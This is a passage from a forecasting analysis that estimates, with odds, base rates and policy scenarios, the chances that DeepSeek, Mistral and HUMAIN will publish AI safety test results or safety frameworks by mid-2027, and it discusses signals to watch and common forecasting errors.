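The base rate comes from SemiAnalysis's count of releases by nine Chinese companies, which China Economic Review lists as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Only nine of their 857 releases had safety results by launch day. Counting only flagships, at an assumed ten per company, could raise the rate to 10 percent. That rate is generous for past releases, but a 2027 flagship should do better than a 2022 one, so the starting odds are 1 to 9.

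The strongest evidence for a higher estimate is DeepSeek's promise to include safety information in future model cards. A company that is going to publish results might have a 50 percent chance of making such a promise a year ahead, compared with 10 percent for a company that isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5.

The forecast probability would be higher if DeepSeek's promise were clearer. 程 reports that the cards will summarize the results, but ChinaTechNews describes only a confirmation statement that lists the risks DeepSeek evaluated and its reasons for releasing the model. DeepSeek could keep that version of the promise without reporting any results. The timing is also uncertain because DeepSeek approves its hosted service and its downloadable weights separately. A card could come out with the weights, weeks after the public started using the model online.

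Concordia's assessment deserves a smaller update, with an extra ratio of only 1.5, because it and the policy came out a week apart and probably reflect the same decision by the same managers. It still counts as evidence because DeepSeek paid for it and let an outsider publish embarrassing findings, which a secretive company would not do. Concordia also needed only ordinary access to DeepSeek's API, the interface that outside programs use to query a model. DeepSeek could give testers that access a few weeks before a launch, and Concordia now has its tests ready.

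(1 × 5 × 1.5) to 9 = 7.5 to 9, or about 45 percent

The forecasts include no separate update for GLM-5.3's model card, which had cyber results, because it may already be one of the nine that SemiAnalysis counted. Z.ai released the weights before that count ended in September.

### Mistral and the European law

The base rate for Mistral should come from companies that missed the deadline to publish a framework. Half of the foreign Seoul signatories with access to American chips published one, but Mistral did not, so 50 percent is the wrong base rate. Six of the original signatories had no framework in December 2025, and the Future of Life Institute found that two of them, Mistral and Z.ai, still had none six months later. A base rate of 15 percent for the next 13 months reflects that Mistral could still publish a framework but probably won't.

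Mistral's customers give it a reason not to change its mind. Its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Nolan that customers in regulated industries request "business continuity" most. This doesn't justify lowering the estimate further, because the same attitude probably helps explain why Mistral missed the deadline, and the base rate already includes that.

The new factor is European law, which probably requires a safety framework for Large 4. Multiplying odds of 3 to 17 by a likelihood ratio of 3 gives 9 to 17, or a probability of about 35 percent.

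Three may look low for a legal duty, but the duty doesn't extend to full publication. Breaking the question into steps gives a rough check:

| Step | Probability (author's judgment) |
|---|---|
| The duty applies to Large 4 or a successor in time | 80% |
| Mistral writes a framework, given the duty | 90% |
| It publishes the framework or a substantial summary | 55% |
| The public version has thresholds and release consequences | 80% |

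A published framework can still fail at the last step. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure in xAI's framework that connects crossing a threshold to a deployment decision, so that framework would not meet this question's criteria.

Multiplying the four steps gives about 32 percent. If the duty doesn't apply, Mistral might still publish voluntarily, which adds 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points. The total is again 35 percent. One person chose both sets of numbers, so their agreement is only limited support for the forecast, but it shows that a ratio of 3 is compatible with a fairly strong belief that the law will work.

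### HUMAIN and its neighbor's example

None of the five other non-signatories in the comparison group (SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage, Sarvam and Apertus) was on METR's list of companies with frameworks. An old rule for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

(0 + 1) / (5 + 2) ≈ 14 percent

That is too high for HUMAIN. Most of these developers have existed for years without publishing a framework, and HUMAIN has 13 months to do so. Its best-known in-house model, the Arabic-language ALLaM, had 34 billion parameters in 2025, so HUMAIN can fairly say that its models pose no frontier risk. DeepSeek published a framework despite being outside the Seoul commitments, but it had a model near the open-weight frontier. A base rate of 5 percent seems reasonable.

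G42 is the best reason for a higher estimate, because it is another state-linked Gulf company that needs American licenses, and it has a framework. But G42 had signed at Seoul, and so had TII, which published nothing. A ratio of 2 raises HUMAIN's odds from 1:19 to 2:19, or about 10 percent.

### Three possible American policies

The three estimates so far assume that American policy stays roughly as it was in December 2026. Two other policies could change them. "Tighter denial" means a new American rule that reduces a program's legal supply of chips or models. For Mistral, that could be a second suspension of its access to American models. "Access on safety terms" means a published agreement that makes access to chips or models conditional on named safety practices, together with regular meetings between technical staff.

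The policy in force on June 30, 2027 determines which case applies. Without a cutoff, a forecaster could attribute a framework released in March to a policy announced in December.

The multipliers below are relative to the "no change" odds. All the inputs are the author's judgments, informed by the earlier ranges for denial and outreach.

| | DeepSeek | Mistral | HUMAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 15% | 5% |
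| Updates | ×5, ×1.5 | ×3 | ×2 |
| **Forecast under no change** | 45% | 35% | 10% |
| Multiplier for tighter denial | ×0.8 | ×0.9 | ×1.0 |
| **Forecast under tighter denial** | 40% | 32% | 10% |
| Multiplier for access on safety terms | ×1.5 | ×1.3 | ×3 |
| **Forecast under access on safety terms** | 56% | 41% | 24% |
| Chance of tighter denial, no change, access | 35%, 60%, 5% | 10%, 85%, 5% | 20%, 70%, 10% |
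| **Combined forecast** | 44% | 35% | 11% |

The combined forecast weights each policy's result by the chance of that policy. For DeepSeek:

0.35 × 40% + 0.60 × 45% + 0.05 × 56% ≈ 44%

Tighter denial lowers DeepSeek's odds only a little, because the company is already under heavy controls and wrote its policy anyway. HUMAIN's multiplier for tighter denial is 1.0 because the effect could go either way. A company that loses its chips has less to gain from pleasing the US government, but the UAE responded to the 2023 restrictions by aligning its security standards with American ones. HUMAIN has the largest multiplier for access on safety terms because it wants a lot of chips and has no equally good alternative supplier.

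The sum of the three forecasts is 0.9, so a forecaster who accepts them should expect about one "yes". If the three outcomes are independent, the chance of three "no" answers is

0.56 × 0.65 × 0.89 ≈ 32 percent

so a complete blank would be only weak evidence that the estimates were too high.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed. The last row for each company shows the range from its least to its most favorable policy.

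| Company | Input | Range tried | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Weight on the model-card promise | ×2 to ×10 | 24% to 61% |
| DeepSeek | Base rate | 5% to 15% | 27% to 56% |
| DeepSeek | American policy | Tighter denial to access | 40% to 56% |
| Mistral | Effect of European law | ×1 to ×8 | 15% to 59% |
| Mistral | Base rate | 10% to 25% | 25% to 50% |
| Mistral | American policy | Tighter denial to access | 32% to 41% |
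| HUMAIN | Base rate | 2% to 10% | 5% to 20% |
| HUMAIN | Weight on G42's example | ×1 to ×3 | 6% to 15% |
| HUMAIN | American policy | No change to access | 10% to 24% |

A forecaster would improve the DeepSeek forecast most by learning how seriously the company takes its own promise, and the Mistral forecast most by learning what the European Commission demands and how much of Mistral's response will be public. American policy matters less for both companies. It is nearly the largest influence only for HUMAIN, whose base rate is also the hardest to justify.

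The disagreement over whether denial backfires changes the DeepSeek forecast by only about five percentage points. Someone who thinks it does might set the multiplier for tighter denial at 0.5, which lowers the combined forecast to 40 percent. A forecaster who thinks safety norms depend entirely on domestic factors would set all the policy multipliers to 1 and get 45 percent. The two should disagree more about foreign testing before release and about later dates.

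### Comparing published forecasts

A forecaster should search the prediction sites on the day of the forecast, because anyone can open a question on a site like Manifold and prices can change within hours. The forecaster should check a question's wording as carefully as its price. A market on whether DeepSeek will "publish a system card" in 2027 would resolve yes even if the card had no test results, so it should trade above 44 percent. The busiest AI markets on Polymarket in 2025 were on which company would have the top-ranked model, which doesn't help forecast safety practices.

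The LessWrong essay on emergency response measures put the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests for frontier risks at less than one in five. That is compatible with the 44 percent estimate, because DeepSeek could publish results from mediocre tests and still get a "yes". Together, the two estimates suggest that any results DeepSeek publishes will probably come from tests weaker than the best available.

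A forecast that depends on a company's own document can become impossible to score if the company rewrites the document. For its 2025 survey, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the risk levels that OpenAI would report for its models under its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote the framework, dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked, and abolished the "low" and "medium" levels, so forecasts of a "medium" persuasion risk could no longer be scored. The DeepSeek question therefore uses the four risk areas in the December 2026 version of DeepSeek's policy, even if the company later changes them.

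If a forecaster finds a market with nearly the same wording and a decent number of traders, a simple way to combine it with the estimate here is to take the geometric mean of the odds. With an invented market price of 30 percent for DeepSeek:

√(0.79 × 0.43) ≈ 0.58, or about 37 percent

### How these forecasts go wrong

The easiest mistake is to treat documents as proof of practice, because documents are what outsiders can see. DeepSeek published a policy on December 3, but that doesn't show that the company now tests its models thoroughly or would hold back a dangerous one. The documents themselves are also weak: *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored them on 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from aviation and nuclear power, and found a median of only about 18 percent. The Future of Life Institute compared what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI told the public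 with how their companies behaved, and it calls stated commitments an unreliable proxy for practice.

Safeguard figures have a similar problem. Mistral's 96.6 percent score comes from fixed sets of harmful requests. DeepSeek's safety scores fell sharply when Concordia's testers adapted their attacks, and Mistral's could too.

A forecaster who makes this mistake will do well on questions about publishing and badly on questions about testing or delaying, and nearly all the misses will be in the same direction. Keeping a separate Brier score for each rung of the adoption ladder reveals the pattern, which a single average would hide.

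**Forecasters who blame chip denial for the effects of law or rivalry** will react too strongly to news about chips. When the Commerce Department tightened its export controls in mid-November 2026, a forecaster who thought denial was the main cause of weak safety practice would have lowered DeepSeek's odds of adopting safety norms. Less than three weeks later, the company published a safety framework that it had probably been writing for months.

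Supporters of open chip sales could make the opposite mistake if Mistral publishes a framework in 2027, by crediting its full access to chips. Mistral had the same access before the law changed, so access alone would not explain the new framework. Forecasts that overstate the effect of access are too low for denied programs and too high for supplied ones. A forecaster can catch this error early by writing down, before the outcome is known, which other causes could produce the same result.

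**Counting related evidence twice** produces forecasts that are far too confident. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), Yicai Global and ChinaTechNews all covered the same twelve-page document. Three articles about one document are one piece of evidence. The document's contents are also closely related. If a forecaster gave a ratio of 5 each to the policy, the ethics committee and the promised model cards, the odds would become

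(1 × 5 × 5 × 5) to 9 = 125 to 9, or about 93 percent

compared with 36 percent from counting the document once. Two symptoms are a probability that jumps to an extreme after a single day's news, and a record in which events forecast at over 90 percent happen much less often than that.

**Treating one company as a nation** changes the question without anyone noticing. Suppose each of the other eight Chinese companies in SemiAnalysis's count has a 10 percent chance of publishing results by the launch of its best new model, and the nine outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one of the nine does it is

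1 − 0.56 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 76 percent

and the chance that all nine do is close to zero. "Will China publish dangerous-capability results?" could mean either of these, or the 44 percent for DeepSeek. The companies also influence one another and answer to the same regulators, so the real chance of at least one success is probably somewhat lower than 76 percent. In Saudi Arabia, the government's data and AI authority could issue national safety guidelines in 2027. That would be a real change in Saudi policy, and the HUMAIN question would still resolve "no". This mistake shows when a forecaster has to argue after the close that the country moved in the predicted direction although the named company didn't.

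### Signals that should change the forecasts

Judging by its version numbers, DeepSeek has released new models roughly every two to four months in 2026, with V4 Pro releases on April 24 and August 13 and an update to V4.1 Flash on October 17. So its next release will probably come well before the question closes. That release may not resolve the question, but its model card will show how DeepSeek interprets its promise.

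The multipliers in the next table are also the author's judgments, and they apply to the combined forecasts.

| Date | Signal | Change in odds | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2026 | Washington and Beijing announce a technical group at the G20 summit and name the institutes that will take part | ×1.2 | DeepSeek 44% → 49% |
| First DeepSeek release under the policy, likely by spring 2027 | Its card has real results by launch day | ×3 | DeepSeek 44% → 70% |
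| Same release | Its card only confirms that an assessment took place | ×0.3 | DeepSeek 44% → 19% |
| Any month, checked monthly | Mistral lists Large 4 as a model with systemic risk | ×1.5 | Mistral 35% → 45% |
| Any month, checked monthly | Mistral lists Large 4 as an ordinary general-purpose model | ×0.5 | Mistral 35% → 21% |
| Day of publication | A new American license for HUMAIN requires safety practices | ×2.5 | HUMAIN 11% → 24% |
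| Day of signing | HUMAIN joins the Seoul commitments | ×3 | HUMAIN 11% → 27% |
| June 30, 2027 | No framework yet, and no other news | Less time left | Mistral 35% → 18%; HUMAIN 11% → 5% |

Mistral gives the legal classification of its models on its website, and the entry for Large 4 would be very useful to a forecaster. If HUMAIN joined the Seoul commitments, that would be some evidence that it will adopt a framework, since two of the four companies that signed late, Magic and Nvidia, had one by December 2025.

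The last row assumes that publication is equally likely on any day. About 47 percent of the forecast period will remain on June 30, so Mistral's chance becomes

1 − (1 − 0.35)^0.47 ≈ 18 percent

DeepSeek's forecast shouldn't decline in the same way, because its question depends on what happens at a launch, not on how many quiet months have passed.

Some news should barely change the forecasts. DeepSeek may well sign another industry pledge at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, usually held in July, but this would add little because its own policy already makes a more specific promise. A new benchmark record from Mistral would matter only if it came with a larger training run that made the European duty more certain to apply. If two signals have the same cause, such as a US-China technical group followed a month later by DeepSeek's invitation to a foreign tester, the forecaster should use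 the larger multiplier and add only a little for the other signal.
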